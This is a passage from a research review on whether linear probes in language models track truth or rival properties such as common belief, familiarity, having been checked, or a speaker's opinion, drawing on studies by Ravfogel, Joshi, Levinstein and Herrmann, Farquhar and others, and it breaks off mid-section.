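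The group then repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as which language a person speaks. They made false versions by substituting another answer of the same type, joined statements in pairs that were both true or both false, and trained small transformers (the standard design for language models) on these pairs. The same two phases appeared, and by the end of training a probe on the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. Each model learned only one kind of fact, so the experiment doesn't explain why a direction fitted to one topic in a large model can work on another.

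### Tests in models trained on ordinary text

The hypothesis predicts that a model will rely less on its stored facts after reading false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B using statements about the languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability of the right answer was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Adding three times the mass-mean direction, μ₊ − μ₋, to the activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences.

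Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither shows where the model's behaviour came from. Models tend to continue many kinds of pattern in a prompt. After two sentences that pair people with the wrong languages, this tendency could produce the same drop even if false statements didn't cluster in the pretraining text.

Copies of a model saved throughout pretraining, called checkpoints, are more informative about how the direction develops. Ravfogel and colleagues studied the checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an openly released model. At each one, they measured how often the model completed a fact correctly, how well a linear probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true, and how much less certain the model was after false statements than after true ones.

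| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC | Extra uncertainty after false statements (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Memorization rises fastest early in training, and the extra uncertainty keeps growing after memorization has slowed. But the probe improves while the model is still learning facts, so the phases overlap far more than in the small model. Ravfogel and colleagues think this may be because a real model's training keeps introducing new facts. They also found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds gradually over many layers. The small model shows that training on prediction alone can produce a truth direction, but large models probably compute theirs differently.

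Progress may also be less steady than it appears from these figures. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested many checkpoints of OLMo3, another open model. Their prompts contained obviously true or false claims with labels, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Across checkpoints, the model repeatedly switched between following what is true and following what sounds true, even late in training.

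Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for limited space in the model, and that the most recent training data affects which one the model uses. They measured the model's answers, so the truth direction may have been more stable than the model's use of it. Still, a model that learns to separate truth from plausibility at one point in pretraining can apparently stop doing so later.

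### Do false claims cluster in real text?

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is partly a claim about training text. For evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues used documents in which annotators had marked each event as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened ("certain-false"), or uncertain. About 2.09% of the events marked as certain either way were certain-false. If these were spread at random, both events in a pair from the same document would be certain-false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high.

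The documents are the opening sections of Wikipedia articles (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *MAVEN*), although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. About a third concern military conflicts and a tenth concern hurricanes.

The labels are a bigger problem. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who added them in *MAVEN-Fact*, told annotators to judge each event only from the text and ignore anything else they knew. "Certain-false" therefore means that the article presents the event as not having happened. In "The storm did not reach the coast", the event "reach" would be certain-false, although the sentence may well be true. In "NASA staged the Moon landing in a studio", the event "staged" would be certain-true, although the sentence is false.

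So the statistic shows that events that did not happen tend to appear in the same articles. An article about a cancelled concert tour, for instance, may mention several such events. The statistic doesn't show that false claims cluster, and Wikipedia introductions would be a poor place to look for that, since most of their claims are probably true.

Even if the labels did mark false claims, the clustering would be weak. In the four-token world, a model can tell almost perfectly from the first attribute whether the second will be correct. If the truth of two statements is only loosely related, knowing whether the first is true saves only the information, in Harding's sense, that this gives about whether the second is true. For the Wikipedia figures, the saving is about 0.0003 bits per pair, compared with 0.15 bits if the two statements were always both true or both false. A model could gain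 more by combining evidence from many statements in a document, and false claims may cluster much more on conspiracy sites than non-events do on Wikipedia. The hypothesis is therefore plausible, but testing it would require fact-checked claims grouped by document.

### "True" means most frequent

In the four-token world, an attribute is correct only because it is the one that most often follows its subject. A model trained on texts that mostly gave Rome as the capital of France would store "Rome" and treat texts with "Paris" as false.

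Scattered errors have little effect on what the model stores. If only 5% of the texts were truthful and the rest contained an attribute picked at random from 512, the correct attribute would still appear about 5.2% of the time and each wrong one only about 0.2%. Errors shared by many texts are a much greater threat, and people often copy unchecked claims from one another.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training favours correct answers when they are no more common than wrong ones. The models learned from 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, while in another all wrong solutions to problems of the same type followed one false rule.

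Krestnikov added up the probabilities that a model gave to the correct solution and to every error the program could have produced, then calculated the correct solution's share of the total. A model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50%.

| Type of error | 86 million parameters | 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 59.0% | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 49.3% to 50.7% |

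The larger models learned from a bigger set of similar problems. Models modestly favoured the correct solution over random errors, but generally not over a consistent false rule. The smaller model scored slightly below 50% against the false rule, probably because the correct solutions in its test were slightly longer. The exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem. Against that rule, the correct solution's share was 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation backed by measurements for this exception.

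When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the model usually preferred the false solution. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. This counts against the idea that training by itself filters out unchecked claims, because many folk remedies and superstitions are consistent and widely repeated, which makes them more like the false rule than the random errors.

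A more common test, which compares the correct solution with only one possible error, makes the preference for correct solutions over random errors look much stronger. On that test, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution in 87% of cases. Much of that preference arises because the probability of a wrong solution is divided among many alternatives.

### The truthful persona

Joshi and colleagues call each source of text an agent and a group of similar agents a persona. For example, the BBC and the New York Times may share a formal style and many beliefs, while InfoWars and similar sites share a different style and other beliefs. A model that learns these groups can infer which kind of speaker probably wrote a passage and continue it accordingly.

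No single source is right about everything, so to learn a general truth signal this way, the model has to connect sources that are right about different subjects, such as medical agencies, encyclopaedias and physics textbooks, through features they share. Joshi and colleagues do not specify these features. They count a statement as truthful if it agrees with facts that most experts in the field accept.

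They first tested whether a model's activations show that an answer will be false before the model writes any of it. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca and trained linear probes on its activations for the question alone. The best probe, at layer 17, had an F1 score of about 65%. (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it identifies. Here it is averaged over truthful and untruthful answers.) The score was at chance when the probe had access only to the instruction before the question, and it rose as the probe had access to more of the question.

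This is weak support for a persona. Joshi and colleagues report that the probes were at most about 70% accurate. On a test sample, 61% of Alpaca's answers were untruthful, so always guessing "untruthful" would do nearly as well on such a sample. The probe may also detect a false assumption in the question, as in "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?", or the question's difficulty. It did better than chance in five of the six largest topics, so the topic can't fully explain its accuracy.

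Joshi and colleagues got more striking results from fine-tuning. They trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The questions cover unrelated facts, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality shouldn't teach a model anything about climate. They also trained one version on false answers and two on ordinary question sets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO.

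| Training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Fine-tuning on true answers raised truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on ordinary question sets didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the improvement. Truthfulness improved even on topics that Joshi and colleagues had left out of training, and training on a fifth of the questions worked as well as training on four fifths. The model probably learned a general way of answering, because so few examples could hardly have taught it the facts it lacked.

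That general way of answering might be a truthful persona or something narrower. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, because many questions contain a false assumption. On 83 questions from another set of misconceptions, true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of about 11 points on each figure. False answers had a clearer effect, lowering truthfulness to 31%. So there is better evidence that models generalize falsehood beyond TruthfulQA than that they generalize truth.

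Later work applies the idea to finished chatbots. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes the Persona Selection Model, in which a language model learns personas during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them to produce the assistant's behaviour.

### Speakers in an arithmetic world

To link personas to the training text, Joshi and colleagues built an artificial world of equations. Each equation begins with its speaker's name, followed by two numbers, an operator and a result. They gave each operator two meanings and randomly chose one to be "true". If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, the true result for 3 and 2 is 5 and the false result is 1. Truthful speakers use the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful speakers use it at most 20% of the time.

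Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on two versions of this world. In one, speakers A and B were truthful for every operator, and C and D for none. In the other, each speaker was truthful for a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group. They then trained a linear probe on half of the operators to predict, just before the result, whether the model's answer would be true, and tested it on the other half. The probe did better, and its results varied less, when there was a truthful group.

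A second experiment tested whether a model would extend a speaker's habits to an operator it had never seen that speaker use. Speakers A, B and C used all four operators in training, with T for truthful and U for untruthful:

| Version | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful group | T T T T | T T T T | U U U U |
| No truthful group | T T U U | U U T T | U T U T |

Four more speakers used only the first three operators. One of them, G, was truthful on all three. When the training data included a truthful group, the model tended to produce true answers for G on the fourth operator as well. Without that group, it tended to produce false ones, apparently because G resembled A on the first two operators and A was untruthful on the fourth. So the training data had to include the same speakers giving true answers across operators, not just a true answer for every operator.

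In an earlier version of the paper, Joshi and colleagues also used linear probes to study how the model chooses between the true and false answers. Just before the result, the probes recovered the true answer to the fourth operator in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%, whichever speaker came first. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation got 45% to 48% and 24% to 25%. The model seems to compute both answers and then use the speaker to pick one. This could explain why a little fine-tuning affects TruthfulQA so much, since it would only need to change which answer the model picks.

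The probing experiment shows how a model can learn that speakers fall into groups, but its training text contains no information about which group is right. Both groups are consistent, and each is the mirror image of the other. If the experimenters swapped the meanings of "true" and "false", A and B would become the untruthful speakers, but the equations would not change. For one group to be the truthful one, something else has to connect it to the world.

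In ordinary text, this could happen through accurate predictions, as in the anniversary example, or because sources that describe the same world agree more often than sources that make things up. Joshi and colleagues also mention fact-checking websites, whose verdicts could label a few statements. But they expect models not to generalize to contexts where the training text contains no true statements.

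### What the two accounts imply about unchecked claims

The two accounts are compatible, and Ravfogel and colleagues present theirs as a simple way to quantify the persona hypothesis. But the accounts differ in the evidence a model uses, so they lead to different predictions for some of the claims that matter most here. In the four-token world, the model has to compare a claim with a stored fact, and style plays no part, while in the arithmetic world it can use the speaker's name before any claim appears.

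| Claim | Comparing with stored facts | Recognizing the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| An unchecked claim that most texts repeat | Looks true | Depends on who usually repeats it |
| An unchecked claim that no other text mentions | No stored fact to compare, so only nearby claims help | Looks true if the speaker seems reliable |
| A careful new measurement that contradicts most texts | Looks false | Looks true if the report resembles other reliable reports |
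| An invented result in the style of a medical journal | No stored fact to compare, so only nearby claims help | Looks true |

Under both accounts, a model doesn't respond directly to whether somebody checked a claim, but checking can still affect the model indirectly. People who check their claims are presumably right more often, so their texts should agree more with other accurate texts. A model could then treat their unfamiliar claims as more likely to be true too.

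Suppose half of all sources are careful and get 95% of their claims right, while the rest get 70% right. Before reading anything from a source, a model should give the source's first claim an 82.5% probability of being true. If the source makes five claims that the model can compare with stored facts and all five are right, the probability that the source is careful rises from 50% to 82%, and the probability that its next, unfamiliar claim is true rises to 91%. If two of the five are wrong, the probability that the next claim is true falls to 72%. A model that learned to do this would be better able to judge claims that appear nowhere else in its training text.

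This guide applies to the source as a whole. A geographical survey might give a mountain's measured height and, in the next sentence, repeat a local story about how the mountain got its name. Both sentences have the same author, style and neighbours, so a model using this guide would treat them as equally credible, although somebody checked only the first. To tell them apart, a model would need traces of checking beside each claim, and neither group trained models on text with such traces.

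## Truth, common belief or having been checked

A probe that separates true statements from false ones could be responding to truth, common belief or whether somebody checked the claim. These properties nearly always go together in the usual lists of statements, so testing a probe on those lists can't show which one it responds to.

### Properties that coincide with truth

A probe learns to predict the label on a statement, so researchers need statements whose labels nobody would dispute. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this excludes sentences such as "France is hexagonal" or the claim that Caesar invaded Gaul out of ambition. The true statements that remain are mostly well known and easy to look up. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that a probe could track in such a dataset instead of truth. The table gives nine of them, each with a case where the property and truth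 differ.

| Rival property | Case where it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| True, and contains no negation | Paris is not in Japan. |
| True, and in the style of Wikipedia | Paris? That's in France, mate. |
| True, and verifiable | Whichever of the two statements about sneezes in 1911 is true |
| True, and socially acceptable to say | A true remark about the host's bad cooking |
| True, and commonly believed | The Great Wall is not visible to the naked eye from the Moon. |
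| True, or believed by most Westerners | The Great Wall is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. |
| True, or asserted in textbooks | Humans have five senses. |
| True, or ambiguous | France is hexagonal. |
| Accepted by the scientific community | A theory that scientists accept today and will later abandon |

Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives by adding the right statements, as Marks and Tegmark did by adding statements containing "not". Verifiability is harder to rule out because somebody has to verify a statement before labelling it reliably, so "true" and "true and verifiable" apply to the same statements on any list with reliable labels. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted belief and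 factual truth.

Checking coincides with truth in the lists because researchers take most of the true sentences from compiled records and make most of the false ones by altering true ones. The lists therefore contain few lucky guesses and few careful measurements that went wrong.

A handful of exceptions wouldn't help much. If a rival property differs from truth on 1% of the statements, a probe that follows the rival perfectly will still be 99% accurate. Researchers need to look separately at the statements where the two differ. The four groups that Lu used to separate correctness from a model's own judgement work for any rival, including common belief:

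| | Commonly believed | Not commonly believed |
|---|---|---|
| True | A: familiar facts | B: surprising truths |
| False | C: popular misconceptions | D: plain errors |

Lu's formulas for correctness and judgement then give T, the part of the activations associated with truth, and R, the part associated with the rival. As before, μ is the average activation of a group.

The usual lists contain almost only groups A and D, so a mass-mean probe has the direction μ_A − μ_D, which equals T + R. The difference between misconceptions and surprising truths, μ_C − μ_B, equals R − T. The probe's average score for misconceptions therefore exceeds its average score for surprising truths by

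(T + R)·(R − T) = |R|² − |T|²

If common belief shifts the activations more than truth does, the probe will on average score misconceptions higher than surprising truths. The earlier example with "Paris is not in Japan" follows the same rule, with the association between names as the rival. There T has length 2 and R has length 4, so the gap is 16 − 4 = 12, which matches the difference between the scores of 6 and −6. A probe's accuracy on groups A and D does not show which of the two parts is longer.

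### Why consistency can't settle it

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) avoids disputed labels by using none. It requires only that a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. Levinstein and Herrmann show that rivals can meet this condition too. Let x be a statement and P the claim that x is commonly believed. Then

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

because either x is both true and commonly believed, or it fails at least one of the two. A probe can satisfy CCS by giving the first probability to a sentence and the second to its negation.

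Such a probe must detect which of the two sentences contains "not", as Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes did. The test is stricter for a probe that applies the same property to both sentences, as the claim about the Great Wall shows.

| Property | "The wall is visible from the Moon" | "The wall is not visible from the Moon" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Commonly believed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
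| True and commonly believed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True or commonly believed | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Consistency counts against the two mixed properties here, provided the training pairs include misconceptions, but common belief passes a consistency test as easily as truth does. Common belief could even pass a test of all the rules of probability, because the share of people who believe a statement obeys those rules exactly if each person has a consistent opinion on every statement. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that testing for all the rules would exclude some rivals but would be far from enough to isolate truth.

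Farquhar and colleagues, who proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property can reach the lowest possible CCS loss, also showed how to turn any existing probe into one that follows a different property, with no change in the loss. Wherever the probe's verdict differs from the desired one, replace both of its probabilities p with 1 − p. A probe that gave 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" now gives 0.1 and 0.9, and its loss is 0.01 in both cases. (For the general proof, they use a slightly corrected loss that removes a bias towards low probabilities.)

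Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that label-free methods do pick up irrelevant properties. They gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews, each followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative. The methods usually identified the right claim. When the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to 50%. Two simpler methods mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly. The activations still differed between right and wrong claims, but less prominently than between the two words, and these methods tend to find the more prominent difference.

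### Probable text

One rival explanation, which researchers can test directly, is that the internal representations track how probable the text is. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of Marks and Tegmark's sentences about cities correlates at 0.85 with the log-probability the model assigns them. For the same sentences with "not", the correlation is −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, even though it makes the sentence false.

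Given these correlations, ranking sentences by probability would give an AUC of about 0.99 on the ordinary sentences and 0.13 on the negated ones, if log-probabilities are roughly normally distributed with the same spread among true and false sentences. Probes trained on probable and improbable text showed a similar pattern. They were accurate on Spanish translations, where truth and probability are strongly correlated, but worse than chance on lists where the two are negatively correlated. Probes trained on city sentences with and without "not" worked well on the negated Spanish sentences, so the truth direction must contain something besides the probability of the text.

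That result doesn't rule out common belief as an explanation. People rarely write "Paris is not in Japan", so the sentence is improbable, but almost everybody would agree with it.

### Popular misconceptions

Misconceptions are a more direct test of common belief, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions about them. *DePass* (2025) trained linear probes on TruthfulQA and on CounterFact, a collection of simple facts that Ravfogel and colleagues also used. The probes' accuracy often exceeded 90% in the middle and late layers of several Llama and Qwen models. A probe that followed only common belief would do badly on TruthfulQA, so this looks like good evidence that the probes follow truth.

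However, the wording of the answers may explain much of this accuracy. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) points out that true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be long and hedged, while false ones are short and confident. The paper attributes its own logistic regression classifier's AUC of 0.73 on the matched pairs to this difference in style. A classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another had an AUC of 0.31, which means it usually scored the misconception higher than the true answer.

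*Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such cues by writing new answers about myths such as ostriches burying their heads in the sand. One of its templates requires the false answer to contain exactly two negations and one hedge, so that a cautious style no longer shows which answer is true. False answers that meet this requirement are hard to write. A first attempt said that ostriches don't hide this way, though people often assume they do, so the supposedly false answer was true.

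Training a probe on misconceptions, even with matched wording, shows only whether the activations contain information that separates misconceptions from truths. To find out what a direction fitted to familiar facts tracks, researchers have to fit it to those facts and then test it on misconceptions without further training.

The result of the better test would still be ambiguous. If the probe classified a misconception as true, it might be tracking common belief, or truth in a model that has the fact wrong. If it classified the misconception as false, it could still be tracking what most texts say, which for well-known misconceptions may be the opposite of what most people believe. For example, most people may think the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, but many of the texts that discuss the question do so to correct that belief.

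Separating truth from what most texts say requires a different kind of case. Suppose a hundred websites copy a misprint that gives a town 90,000 inhabitants instead of 9,000. Two texts give the right figure, and the numbers of voters, pupils and houses fit only that figure. A model that combined this evidence could represent 9,000 as true even though most texts that state the population say 90,000. Krestnikov's experiments give some reason to doubt that models would do this, since the models tested usually preferred a consistent false rule when it was more common than the correct one. If every text is wrong and no other evidence contradicts them, a model trained only on text cannot learn the truth.

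Some evidence suggests that language models represent truth and belief along separate directions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found a direction that separates falsehoods people of a past era believed from falsehoods they didn't, and it was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. This counts against the idea that the truth direction simply marks whatever somebody has believed, although models may represent the beliefs of a past era differently from beliefs that are common now.

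### Recall and familiarity

Truth also tends to coincide with successful recall. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is using stored information, whether or not the result is true. For example, "Barack Obama" often appears near "Chicago". This association can help a model complete a sentence about where he studied, but can also lead it to write that he was born in Chicago. If the model has stored nothing about a person, it has to guess.

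Cheang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about facts from Wikidata, a public database. To classify the wrong answers, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as a guess otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 guesses.

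They then tested how well several signals separated correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUCs for LLaMA.

| Signal | Association-driven errors | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activation at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Views of the subject's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

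Page views detected guesses nearly as well as the activations did, even though they carry no information about which answer the model gave. So a probe can predict correct answers quite well just by detecting whether the subject is familiar. But for association-driven errors, page views and probability were no better than chance, while the last activation still reached 0.69. This weak signal suggests the activations contain some information about correctness beyond how well known the subject is.

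The contrast may also exaggerate the problem. Cheang and colleagues selected association-driven errors that relied on the subject's name as heavily as correct answers do, so some similarity was bound to appear, though they also found it in other measurements. They took the last token's activation from the last layer, where truth signals are often weaker than in the middle layers. The results don't show how well a probe on a middle layer would classify the finished sentence "Barack Obama was born in Chicago".

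The finding still suggests that unchecked claims are hard to detect. If many texts repeat an unchecked claim, the model stores it like any other association, and recalling it may look much like recalling a fact. Such errors were also most common for popular subjects, where readers might least expect them. They made up 14% of LLaMA's answers and about 29% of its errors for roughly the most popular third of subjects, but only about 1% of both for the least popular.

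Some of the signal isn't specific to the model that gives the answers. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Each probe used activations produced from the question alone, either by that model or by another one. "Consensus" here means that the models succeed and fail on the same questions, not that people agree about the answers.

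The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, another model's activations were usually about as useful as a model's own for predicting whether it would answer correctly. This may be because any two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe that perfectly predicted one model's success on factual questions would therefore be about 80% accurate for another model without using any information about it.

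Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best other model's AUC and a perfect score. This advantage appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew in later layers, as one would expect if it came from facts that only one model had stored. There was no advantage on mathematics questions.

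So these probes probably detected mostly how hard or familiar a question was. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the factual questions to names and nouns, the probes kept much of their predictive power. The result applies most directly to probes that predict correct answers, because these probes didn't judge finished statements. But it illustrates how a rival property that matches the target 80% of the time can hide a real signal as well as be mistaken for one.

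### The model's own verdict

When a model's judgement of an answer conflicts with the facts, the directions Lu derived from mathematics and film questions match the judgement. Lu then applied these directions to MMLU exam questions and to TruthfulQA without further training. In TruthfulQA, the conflicting cases are misconceptions the model accepts and true answers it rejects.

In all 16 combinations of model, source and target, the judgement direction predicted the model's verdict better than chance (AUCs between 0.54 and 0.82), while the correctness direction did worse than chance (AUCs between 0.21 and 0.49). Most of this difference remained after Lu controlled for each answer's likelihood and length. On conflicting answers to mathematics and film questions, even Lu's ordinary mass-mean probes had ranked the wrong answers above the right ones, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.87. Under the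 formula above, this happens when the part associated with the model's verdict is longer than the part associated with correctness.

*Not One Belief* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversation. It trained a truthfulness probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, then applied the same probe unchanged after the user had replied. The probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. The user's reply can't change the facts, so a signal that followed only the facts would not move this way.

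Both results fit the idea that probes detect what the model treats as true. But as Lu mentions, a model may accept an answer because of evidence, familiarity, fluency or a general tendency to say yes. Only a verdict based on evidence would help separate well-supported claims from ones that merely sound familiar.

### A signal for "neither"

A model has too little evidence to judge many claims, and a probe that can only output "true" or "false" misclassifies them. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* therefore trained probes with a third category, "neither". It tested 16 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The "neither" statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia".

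For each model, the study trained three classifiers, each to separate one category of statement (true, false or neither) from the rest, and then combined their scores. The combined classifier could recognize all three categories. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. The directions for true and false also weren't exact opposites. By the study's measure they spanned about 1.9 dimensions, whereas exact opposites would span one.

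A signal for lack of evidence would be useful, because many unchecked claims concern matters that no other text settles. But every "neither" statement in this study contains names that the model has probably never processed before, so the third classifier may only detect unfamiliar names. The study itself calls for tests on more natural examples. Lack of evidence and unfamiliarity can be separated:

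| | Enough evidence to judge | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | Paris is in France. | An even number of people sneezed in Paris on 3 May 1911. |
| Invented names | Every city in Marbate is in Marbate. | Staakess is in Marbate. |

The signal should be strong for both statements in the right-hand column if it marks lack of evidence, and for both in the bottom row if it marks unfamiliarity.

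Other results suggest that unfamiliarity has its own effect. Cheang and colleagues found that when LLaMA guessed, the activation vectors for the subject's name were about 5% shorter in the middle layers than when it answered correctly. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how easily a model's truth judgements shift under new assumptions. Unfamiliar, made-up statements generally shifted them more than statements from familiar fiction did. These results don't show what the "neither" classifier detects, but they make unfamiliarity a serious alternative explanation.

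Even a perfect signal for lack of evidence wouldn't show whether somebody had checked a claim. A superstition that thousands of texts repeat has plenty of support in the model's training data, though nobody has tested it. The height of a remote peak may have no support there, even after a surveyor has measured it for the first time.

### How to test for having been checked

None of the probes described so far compares checked and unchecked claims that are equally true. A suitable experiment would need all four combinations:

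| | The writer checked | The writer did not check |
|---|---|---|
| True | A height from an accurate survey | The same height, guessed correctly |
| False | A height from a survey with a faulty instrument | A height that the writer made up |

The simplest version would give the model passages that describe how each writer arrived at the height, then train a probe to separate checked claims from unchecked ones within each row of the table. The main risk is that the probe learns to detect words such as "measured", so some unchecked passages should use those words. For instance, a writer might measure a neighbouring peak twice and assume that this one is equally high. Some checked passages should describe a method without naming it, for example by saying that the writer read a barometer at the summit.

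This would show whether a model can recognize a check in the text in front of it. For the sceptical argument, it matters more whether the model retains from training which claims were checked. To test this, researchers could invent several thousand mountains, choose their heights and fine-tune a model on passages about them. Some passages would report a survey and others would only state a height, with each mountain appearing equally often. The researchers would then probe the model on bare sentences such as "Mount Orrel is 2,140 metres high", which give no indication of how the height was found. *Believe It or Not* (2025) has already combined fine-tuning and probing in this way, applying truth probes to models after fine-tuning them on false facts.

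Storing the difference between surveyed and guessed heights would also have to help the model predict text. It wouldn't help if both were right equally often, so surveys in the fine-tuning text should be right more often than guesses, perhaps 95% of the time against 70%. Other passages should depend on the real heights, for example by giving the temperature at which water boils on each summit. The test would still compare only claims with the same truth value, so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting truth.

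The test would need a manageable number of claims. With 1,000 checked and 1,000 unchecked claims, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.013, so 0.55 would be clearly above chance. The researchers could also apply an ordinary truth direction, fitted to familiar facts, to the same claims. If checked claims scored higher than equally true unchecked ones, the scores would reflect something about the claims' origins as well as their truth.

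A probe that succeeded on claims about mountains might have learned only to recognize claims checked by survey. The researchers should therefore test it, without retraining, on claims that writers checked in other ways, such as by proving them or looking them up in a parish register.

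## Truth or what a speaker would say

Keeping track of what a writer believes, even when the writer is wrong, helps a model predict the rest of the text. A probe might therefore detect the opinion of whoever is speaking in the text, not the model's own assessment of a claim. The hypothesis that models learn a truthful persona suggests that the probe might instead detect the opinion of a reliable-sounding speaker, which the model would compute even while someone else is speaking.

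Suppose a model plays Charles Darwin in 1882 and processes a sentence about the luminiferous aether, which physicists of the time thought carried light. If the signal follows the current speaker, it should mark the aether as real. If it follows the model's own assessment or a reliable modern speaker, it should mark the aether as a mistake. The model's own assessment and a reliable modern speaker are much harder to tell apart, because they differ only where reliable-sounding sources are wrong and the model has better evidence.

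### Alice's opinion

In another experiment with film reviews, Farquhar and colleagues added a character named Alice to the prompt, describing her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. After each review, they inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. They then asked for the model's own view, and the two possible answers formed the pair that label-free methods such as CCS need. These methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive.

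The model, Chinchilla, still represented the right answer. In plots of its activations, the reviews formed two large groups according to Alice's opinion, and each group split again according to what the review said. Alice's opinion was more prominent than the right answer, as "Banana" and "Shed" had been. Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all of the researchers' experiments. In a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, they had to repeat the opinion several times to get an equally clear result.

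The probes may have detected a repeated word rather than an opinion. Whether Alice says "positive" or "negative", the answer that matches her opinion also repeats her word, and the other answer doesn't. A probe that only detects the repetition would give the same results as one that detects what Alice thinks. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this.

Their next experiment leaves less room for that explanation, because Alice never gives an opinion on the text being classified. The task was to pick the topic of a text from two options. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights. Almost half of them predicted Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on other topics. The two simpler label-free methods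 mostly gave the right topic. A probe could still predict Alice's answers without representing Alice, since the worked examples also make the wrong answer a more likely continuation.

Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have the same problem. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what political groups, superstitious people and celebrities believe, and each set of beliefs could pass a consistency test, just as common belief can.

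They also tried a prompt that introduces a Professor Smith, who takes questions literally and avoids common myths. The prompt made the label-free methods more accurate on TruthfulQA in Chinchilla. But the same instructions without the professor also helped, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had adopted a more reliable persona.

### Sentences that come before a claim

Text can change a truth probe's output even when it has no named speaker. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how probes respond to a claim when a related sentence, the premise, comes before it. They avoided texts about particular people to reduce the risk of measuring somebody's opinion.

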